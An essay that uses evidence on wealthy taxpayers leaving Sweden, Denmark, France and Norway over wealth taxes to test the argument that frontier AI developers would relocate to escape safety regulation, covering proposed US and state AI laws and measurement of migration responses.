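# What the flight of capital from wealth taxes predicts about AI developers escaping regulation

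## The prediction that regulated AI developers will leave

Capital flight is the movement of money, and often of its owners, out of a jurisdiction to avoid its taxes or rules. Critics of wealth taxes have warned of it for decades. Opponents of AI safety rules now similarly predict that if one government regulates frontier developers, they will continue their work elsewhere, as rich taxpayers supposedly did. Frontier developers are the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models among the most capable of their time.

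### Wealth taxes

A wealth tax applies to what a person owns minus what they owe. It is usually due every year, though some proposals involve a single payment. An income tax applies to what a person receives during the year, and a profit tax applies to what a company earns after its costs.

The difference matters most for people whose wealth is mostly shares in a company. For example, a founder might own shares worth $110 million, owe a bank $10 million and draw a salary of $200,000, while the company makes a profit of $5 million and pays no dividend. An income tax of 40% costs the founder $80,000, and a profit tax of 20% costs the company $1 million. A yearly tax of 1% on the founder's net wealth costs the founder another $1 million. That is five times the salary, so the founder has to borrow, sell shares or have the company pay out cash. But liability for a wealth tax usually depends on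 where the owner lives, so the founder could stop paying it by moving away, without moving the company.

In 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion, by 52.8% to 47.2%. The union behind it had expected it to raise $100 billion, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (2026). Critics said the ultrawealthy would leave the state, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), and Google's co-founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, began cutting their ties with California before the vote. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he would stay for eight years. Voters also passed a measure that makes a future wealth tax much harder to enact, as ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*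 (2026) describes.

### Safety rules

A safety rule is any legal duty on AI developers meant to prevent serious harm. The lightest rules require disclosure, such as California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws by their shared focus on transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks (documents setting out how a developer will find and handle severe risks). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on this approach, although the US federal government has opposed state regulation.

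Approval rules go further, because the developer may not release a model until somebody else agrees. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a licensing regime for advanced models in the United States. Like its rivals in Congress, it is not yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as in effect formalizing what the Trump administration already does. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

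Other proposals would limit development itself. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Emergency halting orders would be available almost at once, but most of the act would take 18 months to start, and a company could move in that time. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers his proposal alongside two milder bills.

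A company that would never move its staff to avoid publishing a document might well consider moving them if the alternative were to stop training models. So the plausibility of the prediction that developers will leave depends on which of these rules they face.

### The argument, step by step

Laid out in full, the prediction has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Rich people left countries with wealth taxes in numbers that mattered. (See "How many wealthy people left".)
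2. Their flight forced governments to repeal the taxes. (See "Why wealth taxes were repealed, and what threats to leave achieved".)
3. Havens stand ready for AI too. A haven is a jurisdiction that attracts people, assets or companies by offering lower taxes, weaker rules or secrecy. (See "What tax havens attract, and what an AI haven would have to offer".)
4. AI developers are at least as mobile as rich taxpayers. (See "How far compute can move" and "How far staff, model weights and companies can move".)
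5. A developer that leaves is outside the rule. (See "Rules that apply wherever the developer is based".)
6. Governments cannot block the departure, and they cannot agree on common rules that would make it pointless. (See "Taxes and controls on leaving" and "Agreements between governments that reduced flight".)
7. Therefore safety rules will fail or backfire. (See "How a safety rule differs from a wealth tax in burden and in damage" and "What the wealth tax evidence supports and what it leaves open".)

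The first two premises supply a precedent, which could be false even if the conclusion is true. If developers can leave, escape the rule by leaving and find a willing host, what happened to European tax revenue hardly matters. And even if wealth taxes drove out a great many people, a safety rule could still bind developers if it applied to every model on sale in the country, or if the government could stop the company from leaving.

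Failing is also different from backfiring. Economists use the term "leakage" for the part of a regulated activity that moves beyond a rule's reach. Suppose a rule stops 100 equally dangerous training runs and 30 of them start again abroad. Leakage is 30%, and the rule has still prevented 70 runs. For the rule to backfire, each relocated run would have to be more than 3.3 times as dangerous as it would have been at home (100 divided by 30). That can happen, but predicting it requires a further claim about who leaves and how they behave afterwards.

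### Who makes the prediction

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made that further claim in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), which argues against a moratorium on AI research that would have left safety researchers with models no stronger than GPT-4, a leading model of that year. The essay assumes that one or more Western countries adopt the pause and the rest of the world does not. It predicts that illegal labs inside the pause countries would train models remotely on hardware abroad. The researchers who care least about safety would join labs headquartered in other countries, and many would work for them remotely without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would try to attract AI investment to get ahead, and as they caught up, pressure to lift the pause would grow.

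In this scenario, the employer's address or the location of the rented machines moves to another country, while the researchers and the illegal labs stay where they are.

Belrose thought a worldwide pause very unlikely, because each country could gain economically and militarily by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating. Belrose also opposed such a pause, because a body strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Belrose expected AI progress outside a pause to continue "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace", so even on this account a pause that didn't cover everyone would slow the field a little. The essay's objections are mostly about who would be left doing the work, and about a sudden jump in capability once the pause ended.

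By 2026 the prediction covered much lighter rules. In March of that year, United Nations University published *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, in which its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, wrote that developers who find safety audits too burdensome "might move development to jurisdictions with fewer regulatory restrictions". Avoiding safety rules could then become a competitive advantage, and governments could end up in a race to the bottom. Marwala compared the developers to merchants who escaped a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. The article names no developer that has moved to avoid safety rules.

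Marwala also wants governments to recognise one another's core safety standards, and to demand auditable records of how a developer trained and tested a model before that model may enter their markets. Most opponents of regulation would not like this conclusion. Marwala accepts that developers can move but denies premises 5 and 6 of the numbered argument. Someone can agree with everything Marwala says about mobility and still want more regulation, provided that many countries share it.

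The tax version of the argument is older and more general. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Testing the Limits of Neoclassical Tax Mobility Arguments* (2026), McKenzie argues that governments "are landlocked" while the capital they compete for is "footloose on a global scale", so higher taxes on wealth can easily lower total revenue. The blog post replies that whether people behave this way remains an empirical question. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, argues that a tax on computing power would "drive investment abroad". Because such a tax would fall on AI developers' main input, this argument belongs partly to the debate over wealth taxes and partly to the debate over AI regulation.

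Journalists have explicitly linked the debates over wealth taxes and AI regulation. heise online's *Missing Link* treated Senate Bill 53 and the proposed billionaire tax together as a possible turning point for Silicon Valley. Computer Weekly reported that AI startups were leaving Norway, which it attributed to high taxes on entrepreneurs and the burden of EU regulation, and described fears that a national AI law would drive out more. But the two companies it named, Gelato and the robotics firm 1X, are weak evidence about the effect of AI rules, because both blamed taxes. Gelato was also moving to Sweden, an EU member where the EU's AI Act is law.

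Colorado's AI law drew an exit threat, a statement that one will leave if a rule is adopted, made to influence the decision. Blake Scholl, who runs the Denver aircraft company Boom Supersonic, said, "We might leave", and added that Texas and North Carolina would love to have the company. PYMNTS reported the remark and noted that the data-analysis company Palantir had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami and had cited the law in securities filings as a potential burden. Companies list many potential burdens in such filings, so a listed risk is weaker evidence than a stated reason for moving. Neither company is a frontier developer, and supporters of the law reject the claim that it will drive innovation away.

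States do compete for AI business. Bloomberg Government's *Boston Seizes on California Billionaire Tax to Lure AI Talent* (2026) reports that Massachusetts leaders saw California's proposed tax as a chance to keep AI talent that now passes through Boston's universities and moves west. But a move from Denver to Miami, or from San Francisco to Boston, is within one country, and a federal safety rule would apply before and after it. The American cases are therefore much more relevant to state laws than to the bills in Congress.

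Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive branch could block a frontier company from leaving and probably would. It also says that companies have already tried to use relocation as leverage against regulation.

### What counts as leaving, and how to measure it

A real move relocates people, machines or work to another jurisdiction. For example, a hypothetical developer in country A makes a real move if it ships its chips to country B and 300 of its engineers move there too. A paper move changes only legal residence, ownership or accounting. The same developer makes a paper move if it registers a new parent company in B and transfers its models to that company, while its engineers keep working at the same office in A.

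Companies commonly move on paper, changing their legal home without relocating their operations. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* cites Tesla and SpaceX, which left Delaware on paper when they reincorporated in Texas. Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes, so it can lose a good deal of money from such moves even if no factories leave.

Whether a developer can escape a safety rule by moving only on paper depends on the rule's connecting factor, the fact that brings someone under it. Suppose country A requires safety tests and can choose among three connecting factors. A developer first moves only its registration to country B. Later it also moves its staff and machines there, but still sells to customers in A.

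| Who must run the tests | Still bound after the paper move? | Still bound after the real move? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies registered in A | No | No |
| Anyone who trains a model in A | Yes | No |
| Anyone who sells a model to customers in A | Yes | Yes |

Premise 5 therefore holds for only some rules, depending on how the legislature writes them. Proposition 40 based liability on residence on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, so a billionaire who waited for the result before moving would have been too late to avoid the tax.

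For people, economists measure flight with a migration semi-elasticity: the change in a migration rate, in percentage points, when the share of wealth left after tax rises by one percent. As a formula,

semi-elasticity = (change in migration rate, in percentage points) ÷ (percentage change in the share of wealth left after tax).

Imagine a country with 10,000 wealthy taxpayers, of whom 50, or 0.5%, leave in a normal year. The government introduces a yearly wealth tax of 1%. The share of a fortune left after tax falls from 100% to 99%, a drop of one percent, and departures rise to 70 a year, or 0.7%. The departure rate has gone up by 0.2 percentage points, so the semi-elasticity is −0.2. (The sign is negative because people leave less when they keep more.)

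A newspaper could correctly report that result as a 40% increase in departures or as 20 extra departures out of 10,000 taxpayers. Neither figure shows how much money left. If those 20 people are on average five times as rich as the average wealthy taxpayer, they make up 0.2% of the taxpayers but take 1% of the taxable wealth with them.

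## How many wealthy people left

According to premise 1, enough rich people left countries with wealth taxes to matter. Testing this requires comparing the number of taxpayers who left with the number who would have left without the tax. Lists of famous emigrants are not enough, because some of those people would have left anyway. Economists have made this comparison for Sweden, Denmark, France and Norway, and the estimate for Norway is about 60 times the one for Sweden.

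### Sweden's repeal

Sweden had taxed wealth every year since 1911 when a centre-right coalition unexpectedly won the 2006 election and abolished the tax from January 2007. Few people could have planned for this, so a change in departures straight afterwards probably reflects the end of the tax. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025), since published in the American Economic Review, measured that change using government registers that cover the wealth of every Swedish household and every move into or out of the country.

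In its last years the tax was 1.5% of wealth above a threshold, which for couples was 3 million kronor (a few hundred thousand dollars) in 2006. It exempted pension savings, the shares of many small companies and, most importantly, any private company in which the taxpayer owned more than 25%. After these exemptions, the richest 2% of households paid about 0.5% of their total net wealth a year.

Wealthy Swedes rarely emigrated even while they owed the tax. About 0.2% of the richest tenth left each year, compared with about 0.65% of the poorer half of the population. The rate was higher among the richest 0.1%, at 0.34%, but more people that wealthy arrived each year than left. The taxpayers who emigrated owned only 0.09% of the country's taxable wealth.

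Wealthy people may emigrate at low rates even if the tax drives some of them away, partly because they are older than average and older people move less. So Jakobsen and colleagues compared the richest 2% of households, who always owed the tax, with households between the richest 10% and the richest 20%, who did not, and followed both groups over time. They left out the households in between because many owed the tax only in some years, and people just below the threshold might have emigrated because they expected to owe it soon. People in the comparison group were unlikely to emigrate for that reason, since fewer than 1% of its members in 1999 had reached the top 2% by 2006.

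Before the repeal, the richest 2% emigrated at a higher rate than the comparison group, but the two rates rose and fell together. The gap closed within a year of the repeal. Relative to the comparison group, the emigration rate of the richest 2% fell by 0.05 percentage points, or 30%, from about 17 departures a year per 10,000 people to about 12. So the tax had caused roughly one in three of the departures among the richest 2% before the repeal.

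Sweden stopped collecting full wealth data after abolishing its wealth tax, so for later years the researchers predicted each household's wealth from its earlier holdings, its income and the assets that the registers still covered. Using all years up to 2013, they estimated a migration semi-elasticity of −0.17, which means that an extra 0.17% of the wealthy move abroad each year for each percentage point of wealth tax. Using only directly observed wealth, which was available up to 2008, they estimated −0.13.

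Most of these people really moved. In an ordinary year fewer than 5% of them sold a home, but about 20% did in the year they emigrated. Five years later, around 40% were living in Sweden again.

A wealth tax can also discourage wealthy people from arriving. The researchers could not use the Swedish registers to measure newcomers' wealth consistently before and after the repeal, so they used an estimate from Denmark, where each percentage point of wealth tax reduced yearly arrivals by 0.05% of the wealthy population. With fewer arrivals and more departures combined, a country loses 0.22% of its wealthy residents a year for each percentage point of tax.

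### From yearly departures to missing taxpayers

A loss of 0.22% a year does not add up to 22% over a century, because people don't stay wealthy that long. Jakobsen and colleagues found that Swedes who reach the richest 2% spend an average of 15.1 years of their lives there. They drop out when they die, when they spend or lose money, or when others overtake them, and newly rich people take their places. Someone who emigrated 30 years ago would probably have dropped out by now even if they had stayed, so their departure no longer lowers the number of wealthy residents.

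The researchers therefore used a simple formula for the long-run loss:

share of wealthy residents missing = yearly loss × (average years spent wealthy + 1) ÷ 2.

In a hypothetical country with 10,000 wealthy residents, a new 1% wealth tax causes 17 more of them to leave and 5 fewer to arrive each year, a loss of 22 people. For simplicity, everyone in this example stays wealthy for exactly 15 years. Residents in their first year of wealth have had only one year in which to emigrate, so 0.22% of them are missing. Those in their fifteenth year have had 15 years to emigrate, so a larger share of them is missing.

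| Years since becoming wealthy | Share missing because of the tax |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22% |
| 2 | 0.44% |
| 8 | 1.76% |
| 15 | 3.30% |
| Average over all 15 years | 1.76% |

After 15 years, the country is therefore short about 176 wealthy people, and the shortfall stops growing. With the actual 15.1 years, the formula gives 0.22 × 16.1 ÷ 2 = 1.77%, which is rounded to "about 2%" in the paper's abstract. The statistical margin of error is wide, and anything from roughly 0.8% to 2.7% would fit the data.

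A full percentage point is twice what wealthy Swedes had been paying. The repeal lowered their tax by about half a point and raised the long-run number of wealthy residents by only about 1%.

Counting people understates the wealth lost, because those the tax drove out were somewhat richer than the others. When Jakobsen and colleagues weighted departures by wealth, the semi-elasticity went from −0.17 to −0.30. If arrivals respond as before, the same formula gives a long-run loss of about 2.8% of taxable wealth for each percentage point of tax. These emigrants were also younger, averaging 46 compared with 62 for the whole top 2%, and about twice as likely to own an active business (15% compared with 7%).

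### Denmark and France

Jakobsen and colleagues repeated the analysis in Denmark, since a result from one repeal in one country could be a fluke. Denmark cut its top wealth tax rate from 2.2% to 1% in steps over three years starting in 1989, and abolished the tax in 1997. The researchers compared the richest 1% of Danes with people in the richest 5% but outside the richest 2.5%, and found effects per percentage point of tax very similar to those in Sweden. Unlike Sweden, Denmark taxed owners on the value of their own companies. If founders were much more likely than other rich people to leave when their businesses were taxed, the Danish estimate should have been much larger.

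All these reforms were tax cuts. A government considering a new tax needs to know how people respond to a rise, which may differ from how they respond to a cut. France has recently tried both. The Conseil d'analyse économique (CAE), a council of economists that advises the French prime minister, studied them in *Fiscalité du capital* (2025).

The French tax data do not show everyone's wealth, so the CAE looked at the 1% of households with the highest income from capital, about 380,000 of them. In 2017 only 0.2% of this group left France, roughly half the rate for the whole population (0.38%). The economists then split the group according to how much of this income came from financial assets, such as shares, and how much from property. Two rounds of reform affected the financial investors much more than the property owners:

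- In 2013 the government abolished a low flat-rate option for taxing dividends and interest. Relative to the property owners, financial investors paid an extra 3.3% of their income in tax.
- In 2017 and 2018 it replaced the wealth tax with a tax on real estate alone, and introduced a flat rate of 30% on income from financial assets. That lowered the investors' relative tax by 3.5% of income.

After the 2013 tax increase, the investors' departure rate rose by 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points. The number leaving grew by 32% to 79%, but this was still fewer than one extra departure a year per 1,000 households. After the later cuts, the departure rate fell by at most 0.02 points, while the rate of return to France rose by 0.01 to 0.04 points. The effect of the cuts is harder to isolate because departures had been falling since 2014, and Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union probably discouraged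 some people from moving to London.

The CAE used these results to predict the effect of taking another €4 billion a year from the top 1%, about as much as the French state gave up when it abolished the wealth tax. It estimated that between 0.12% and 1.2% of them would leave in the long run. The upper figure is deliberately cautious because it assumes that the burst of departures around 2013 would continue every year, though it soon faded.

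The French effects are per point of income tax and the Swedish ones are per point of wealth tax, which is a much heavier burden. If wealth earns 4.2% a year, as it did in the Swedish data, a 1% wealth tax takes nearly a quarter of the income from it. The French effects therefore look tiny before conversion, but once the CAE converted the figures, its estimates ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 times the Swedish one.

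A 2023 study by the Institut des politiques publiques (IPP), a French research institute, had reached a similar conclusion for the official evaluation of the 2017–18 reforms. It too started from a departure rate of 0.2%, and it calculated that each point of tax removed by the wealth tax reform lowered that rate by only 0.008 points. But the French and Scandinavian studies are not fully independent, because Camille Landais worked on both the Scandinavian paper and the CAE's, and several of his CAE co-authors had written the IPP's study.

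### The companies and tax revenue left behind

A founder's emigration could do more economic damage than a retired investor's if the founder's company then closes. The damage could be large because the richest 2% of Swedes control private companies that employ about 9% of the country's workers.

Jakobsen and colleagues examined 298 cases in which a wealthy owner left Sweden between 2001 and 2007, and compared the owners' companies with similar ones whose owners stayed. Five years after the departure, the companies had 33% fewer employees than they would otherwise have had. Their value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of purchased goods and services) was 34% lower, and they paid 51% less tax.

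Almost all of this decline came from companies that vanished from the official register. An owner's departure made their company 27 percentage points less likely to stay on the register, but the companies that stayed hardly shrank. Of the companies that vanished, 45% had been absorbed by other Swedish companies, and including the buyers' activity reduced the losses by about 40%. Employees suffered much less than the companies did. Their earnings fell by 4.3%, and their risk of unemployment rose by 0.6 percentage points.

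An owner's departure did considerably less harm than average to the ten most valuable businesses. One company grew so fast after its owner emigrated that the average effect on value added was positive, though not statistically significant, unless the researchers trimmed extreme values from the data. Averages may therefore be misleading when applied to AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and what one of them does could matter more than the average response.

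French companies also shrank after a major shareholder left. The CAE reports that five years after the departure of someone who held at least 10% of a company, its turnover was 15% lower, its wage bill 31% lower and its value added 24% lower. The IPP's summary gives slightly smaller losses of 25% for the wage bill and 20% for value added. These losses are serious, but they affect very few companies. If 0.2% of owners leave in a year and their companies lose 20% of their value added, the loss is 0.04% of the value added of all companies that individuals control. Most of those owners would have left whatever the tax rate, so the loss due to tax is even smaller.

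Jakobsen and colleagues estimated that in Sweden, the departures caused by each percentage point of wealth tax would eventually reduce national employment by 0.02%, investment by 0.07% and value added by 0.10%.

When a wealthy person emigrates, the treasury loses more than the wealth tax, because the emigrant stops paying other taxes too. Income tax made up almost 90% of the tax wealthy Swedes paid. For each extra dollar that a higher wealth tax would raise if nobody changed their behaviour, departures reduce revenue by 22 cents, mostly through lost income tax. People who stay reduce it by another 54 cents by saving less and by rearranging or hiding their assets, according to estimates from the Danish reforms. The government ends up with 24 cents.

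Opponents of wealth taxes could reasonably call that a poor return, but it is poor mainly because of how people who stay behave. Emigration alone does not come close to making the tax lose money. Safety rules could have the same problem if developers stayed and complied only on paper.

### Norway's tax rise of 2022

The evidence from Norway supports the prediction much more strongly. In November 2021, the country's new government announced that it would raise the wealth tax from 0.85% to 0.95%, with a new rate of 1.1% on wealth above 20 million kroner (about $2 million). It also raised the tax on dividends from 31.64% to 35.2%. Both changes took effect in 2022.

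*Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) compares households worth more than 100 million kroner with households worth between 15 and 25 million, whose average wealth tax rate hardly changed. Before the reform, about 0.2% of the richer group emigrated each year, much as in Sweden and France. In 2022 more than 2% did, while the comparison group showed no significant change. The households that left in 2022 had paid 2.3% of the country's wealth tax the year before, compared with less than 1% for those that left in each of the previous five years.

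Blandhol divided the extra departures, 2.54 percentage points, by the rise in the wealth tax rate, 0.25 points, to get a semi-elasticity of −10.16. The reform caused 254 extra departures for every 10,000 people, compared with about 4 if rich Norwegians had reacted as Jakobsen and colleagues found that rich Swedes did.

The findings differ partly because the studies covered different people. The Swedish top 2% included many people with a good house and some savings. Two years before leaving, the average Swedish emigrant's household had taxable wealth of about 3 million kronor. A 0.5% tax on that is 15,000 kronor, or roughly $2,000, a year. Few people would emigrate to save that. The Norwegian households that left in 2022 had an average net wealth of 568 million kroner. For them, the tax rise added about 1.4 million kroner (roughly $140,000) a year to what they already paid.

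Counts of emigrants also suggest that the richest people reacted most strongly. According to Reuters' *Norway’s lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025), 261 people with more than 10 million kroner left in 2022, more than double the usual number. Blandhol's much richer group left at ten times the usual rate. But the Scandinavian and French researchers found only slightly stronger reactions among the richest people in their data, so wealth probably does not explain the whole difference.

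The rise in dividend tax may explain some of the rest. Blandhol attributed all the extra departures to the wealth tax, partly because owners can defer dividend tax by leaving profits in their companies. But the households that left had received 76% of their income as dividends, compared with 50% for the households worth more than 100 million kroner that stayed, although those that stayed were on average only about half as rich. Many owners will also want to take their profits out eventually, and moving abroad first can make that much cheaper.

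Switzerland's popularity with rich Norwegians supports the same conclusion. Switzerland has wealth taxes too, so Norwegians who move there do not escape them entirely, but Reuters notes that it does not tax capital gains as Norway does. Moving there also ends Norwegian tax liability sooner, because Norway normally taxes emigrants for three years after they leave, while its treaty with Switzerland ends their liability on the day they leave.

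Denmark's experience suggests that Norway's tax on private companies doesn't explain why rich Norwegians reacted differently from rich Swedes, whose private companies were mostly exempt. Denmark taxed private companies too, and rich Danes reacted like rich Swedes. Blandhol replies that the Danish evidence is old. Since the 1990s, it has become easier to move around Europe and to run a company from another country.

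The timing of the study could also have inflated the estimate. Blandhol's data end in 2022, and tax rises often bring forward moves that people were already considering. The number of people leaving France was high in 2012 and 2013 but fell back within a couple of years. Norwegians also had a reason to hurry, because until 29 November 2022 they could leave with untaxed gains on their shares, wait five years and then sell without paying Norwegian tax. The section "Taxes and controls on leaving" covers the rules that replaced this. For reasons like these, Blandhol treats the estimate as an upper bound on the long-run response.

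The departures continued in 2023, when another 254 people with more than 10 million kroner left, according to figures from Civita, a conservative think tank, reported by Reuters. The business magazine Kapital found that 105 of the 400 richest Norwegians now live abroad or have passed wealth to relatives who do. Some of them left long before 2022, but the loss among the very richest is still significant.

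### Could Norway lose most of its wealth tax revenue?

Blandhol also modelled the long-run effects. If the model is right, the tax rise would eventually reduce wealth tax revenue by 87.55%.

In the model, entrepreneurs can move abroad but workers cannot. Each year, an entrepreneur chooses between Norway and a foreign country with no taxes, based on the after-tax return in each, the cost of moving and a personal preference for one country. Blandhol set the moving costs and the strength of these preferences so that the model roughly reproduced what happened in 2022, though it produces 1.7 percentage points of extra departures instead of the actual 2.5. Blandhol then calculated where the economy would settle if the new tax rates were permanent.

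If nobody reacted, the higher rates would increase revenue by 23%. But departing entrepreneurs reduce revenue by 108.5% of its original level. The loss can exceed 100% because the people who leave would have paid the new, higher rates. In the model, about 88% of resident entrepreneurs leave (108.5 divided by 123).

A loss as large as 88% depends on treating the 2022 response as permanent and on how long the departures can accumulate. Under the Swedish formula, if an extra 2.54% of very rich Norwegians left every year, and people stayed in that group for 15.1 years on average, Norway would end up with about 20% fewer of them (2.54 × 16.1 ÷ 2). That is still a big loss, but far smaller than 88%. In Blandhol's model, only 2% of entrepreneurs die each year, so they remain entrepreneurs for about 50 years on average and the departures have much longer to add up. The real figure could be above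 20% if very large fortunes last longer than ordinary ones.

The model also leaves out most of the people who pay the tax. Its workers spend everything they earn and own nothing, so only entrepreneurs owe wealth tax. But Reuters reports that 671,639 people, about 12% of the population, paid it in 2023, and the threshold was only 1.76 million kroner (about $174,000). Most of them would save too little by emigrating to make the move worthwhile.

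Revenue has so far risen despite the departures, reaching 0.6% of Norway's GDP, according to Reuters. This doesn't refute a long-run forecast, because even heavy emigration takes years to cancel out the revenue gained from a higher rate. If revenue first rose by 23% and emigration then reduced it by 2.3% a year, it would take about nine years to return to its original level, even if no newly rich Norwegians replaced those who left. The figures to 2025 are therefore compatible with both a modest long-run loss and a severe one.

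The model's forecast for the wider economy is much milder. Output falls by only 1.3%, because many emigrants keep running their companies in Norway. They also escape the wealth tax, so they build up capital faster and can invest more. But the forecast depends partly on workers working almost 18% more, because falling tax revenue reduces the transfers they get from the government. If they responded less, output would fall further.

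To study the companies, Blandhol used owners who left between 2016 and 2020, because it was too early to see what had happened to the companies of those who left in 2022. In the three years after an owner left, company revenue was on average 12.6% lower than at companies whose owners had stayed. This may overstate the harm, because some owners perhaps left when their businesses were already in trouble. Owners who were also chief executives or chaired the board were less likely to leave.

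Premise 1 is therefore wrong about most of the people who paid wealth taxes in Sweden, Denmark and France, but the evidence supports it for Norwegians with more than about $10 million. Frontier developers are probably more like these Norwegians in that they are few and have enough at stake to pay for an expensive move.

### Moves within a country

People move much more readily within a country than between countries. They can often keep their job, and they don't have to learn a new language or settle somewhere their qualifications may not count. As in the American cases, the evidence on these moves mainly concerns state laws.

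Switzerland's cantons set their own wealth tax rates, so they can be compared. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) found that when a canton cut its rate by one percentage point, the taxable wealth that residents reported rose by at least 43% within six years. Using tax records from two cantons, the researchers attributed only 24% of the increase to taxpayers moving and 21% to rising house prices. Extra saving could explain only a small part of the remainder. The researchers suspect that much of the remainder was wealth that people had previously hidden, since Swiss tax authorities rely on taxpayers to declare their own financial assets.

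Moves between cantons therefore increased taxable wealth by about 10% for each percentage point cut in the tax (24% of 43%). The comparable loss from emigration in Sweden was about 2.8%. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but wealth appears to be several times as mobile within a country as across a border.

The most extreme case is Bø, a municipality in northern Norway with a shrinking population. In 2021 it became the first in the country to cut its wealth tax on its own, which lowered the total rate for its residents from 0.85% to 0.35%. Someone with taxable wealth of $1 million could save $5,000 a year by moving there, and someone with $100 million could save $500,000.

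In the first year after Bø cut its wealth tax by half a percentage point, average taxable wealth there rose by about a third, or 66.6% per point of tax cut, according to *Behavioral responses to wealth taxation* (Iacono and Smedsvik, 2023). The number of wealth taxpayers, adjusted for population, rose by only 10.3% per point, so most of the new wealth came from a few very rich arrivals. People who had moved to Bø owned 79% of its residents' net wealth after the cut, up from 19% before.

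Forbes called Bø a "remote tax haven", and it was one for other Norwegian municipalities, which lost the tax that the newcomers had paid them. The national government lost much less, because the newcomers still lived in Norway, owed wealth tax at the lower rate, and paid the same national taxes on their income.

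## Why wealth taxes were repealed, and what threats to leave achieved

Twelve European countries had a wealth tax in 1990, and nine had repealed it by 2025, according to *PROP 40*, a guide that the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published on the Californian proposal. Austria repealed its tax in 1994; Denmark and Germany in 1997; the Netherlands in 2001; Finland, Iceland and Luxembourg in 2006; Sweden in 2007; and France in 2018. Only Norway, Spain and Switzerland still have one, and Spain dropped its tax for three years before bringing it back in 2011.

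According to Premise 2, flight caused these repeals. But a government may also repeal a tax because it fears that people will leave, or because the tax raises little money and annoys many voters.

### The reasons governments gave

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed the repeals in *The Role and Design of Net Wealth Taxes in the OECD* (2018). It found that governments worried about capital flight, especially once money could cross borders freely and rich people had easy access to tax havens. Governments also complained that the taxes cost a lot to administer and raised little. In 2016, revenue ranged from 0.2% of GDP in Spain to 1% in Switzerland. Because of exemptions and avoidance, many of the taxes redistributed little wealth.

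These problems make each other worse. Suppose a government exempts family companies because it fears that their owners will emigrate. Rich people then put more of their money into family companies, and revenue falls. The tax falls mainly on people with an expensive house and some savings, who resent paying when much richer people do not. The government eventually abolishes the tax because it is unfair and raises little, problems that began with the government's fear of emigration.

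Capital flight had little to do with Germany's repeal. In 1995 its constitutional court ruled that the government could not tax houses on values from the 1960s while taxing shares at current prices. The government stopped collecting the tax instead of revaluing every house. The Dutch repeal was partly a change of name. The new system assumed that savings and investments earned 4% a year and taxed that income at 30%, which amounts to a yearly wealth tax of 1.2%.

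Even Rexecode's *Bilan d'ensemble de l'expérience française d'impôt sur la fortune* (2026), a business-backed research institute's very critical history of the French wealth tax, attributes most of the European repeals to low revenue and a failure to reduce inequality.

### Sweden: departed founders and hidden money

The coalition that abolished Sweden's wealth tax in 2007 mainly argued that the tax drove wealthy entrepreneurs abroad, according to Jakobsen and colleagues. As an example, they quote the Liberal leader Bengt Westerberg, who told parliament that the owners of IKEA, Tetra Pak and Hennes & Mauritz had left. They place the speech in the debate on the repeal, but he must have given it at least 12 years earlier, because the Riksdag's parliamentary record *Prot. 1994/95:47* (1994) shows a successor taking over his seat on 1 January 1995. He was also asking for a lower rate, not abolition.

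The speech may belong to an earlier attempt at repeal. A centre-right government in which Westerberg was deputy prime minister abolished the tax in 1994, but the Social Democrats won that year's election and cancelled the repeal before it took effect (Henrekson and Du Rietz, 2014, *The Rise and Fall of Swedish Wealth Taxation*). France similarly dropped its tax in 1987 and restored it in 1989. Changes of government explain the timing of these decisions better than changes in emigration do.

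Taxes did drive out some of Sweden's most famous companies. IKEA moved its headquarters to Denmark in 1973, and Tetra Pak moved to Switzerland in 1981. Göran Grosskopf, a tax expert who helped arrange both moves, said the companies would have stayed if the tax rules of 2010 had applied then, according to The Local's *‘Sweden is a tax paradise’* (2010).

But those rules were very different from those of the 1970s. An owner who needed cash for the wealth tax often had to take a dividend from the company, and the top tax rate on dividends was at least 70%. At a rate of 80%, the owner had to withdraw five kronor to pay one krona of wealth tax. Henrekson and Du Rietz calculate that, in most years between the late 1940s and 1990, the owner of a large family company who paid this way lost between 4% and 6% of the company's value a year, unless a special reduction applied.

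Sweden then stopped taxing most founders on their companies. It exempted shares in unlisted companies in 1991 and the holdings of controlling owners of listed companies in 1997. By 2007, when parliament abolished the tax, the founder of a company like IKEA would have owed no wealth tax on it. The most famous departures were therefore a poor argument for abolishing the tax as it then stood, though they were a good argument against the tax of the 1970s.

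In the last years of Sweden's wealth tax, slightly more rich people moved to the country than left it. Jakobsen and colleagues put the net gain between 1999 and 2006 at about 0.05% a year at the top of the wealth distribution, or five people for every 10,000. More would have stayed without the tax, but politicians who said the country was losing its rich were wrong about the net flow.

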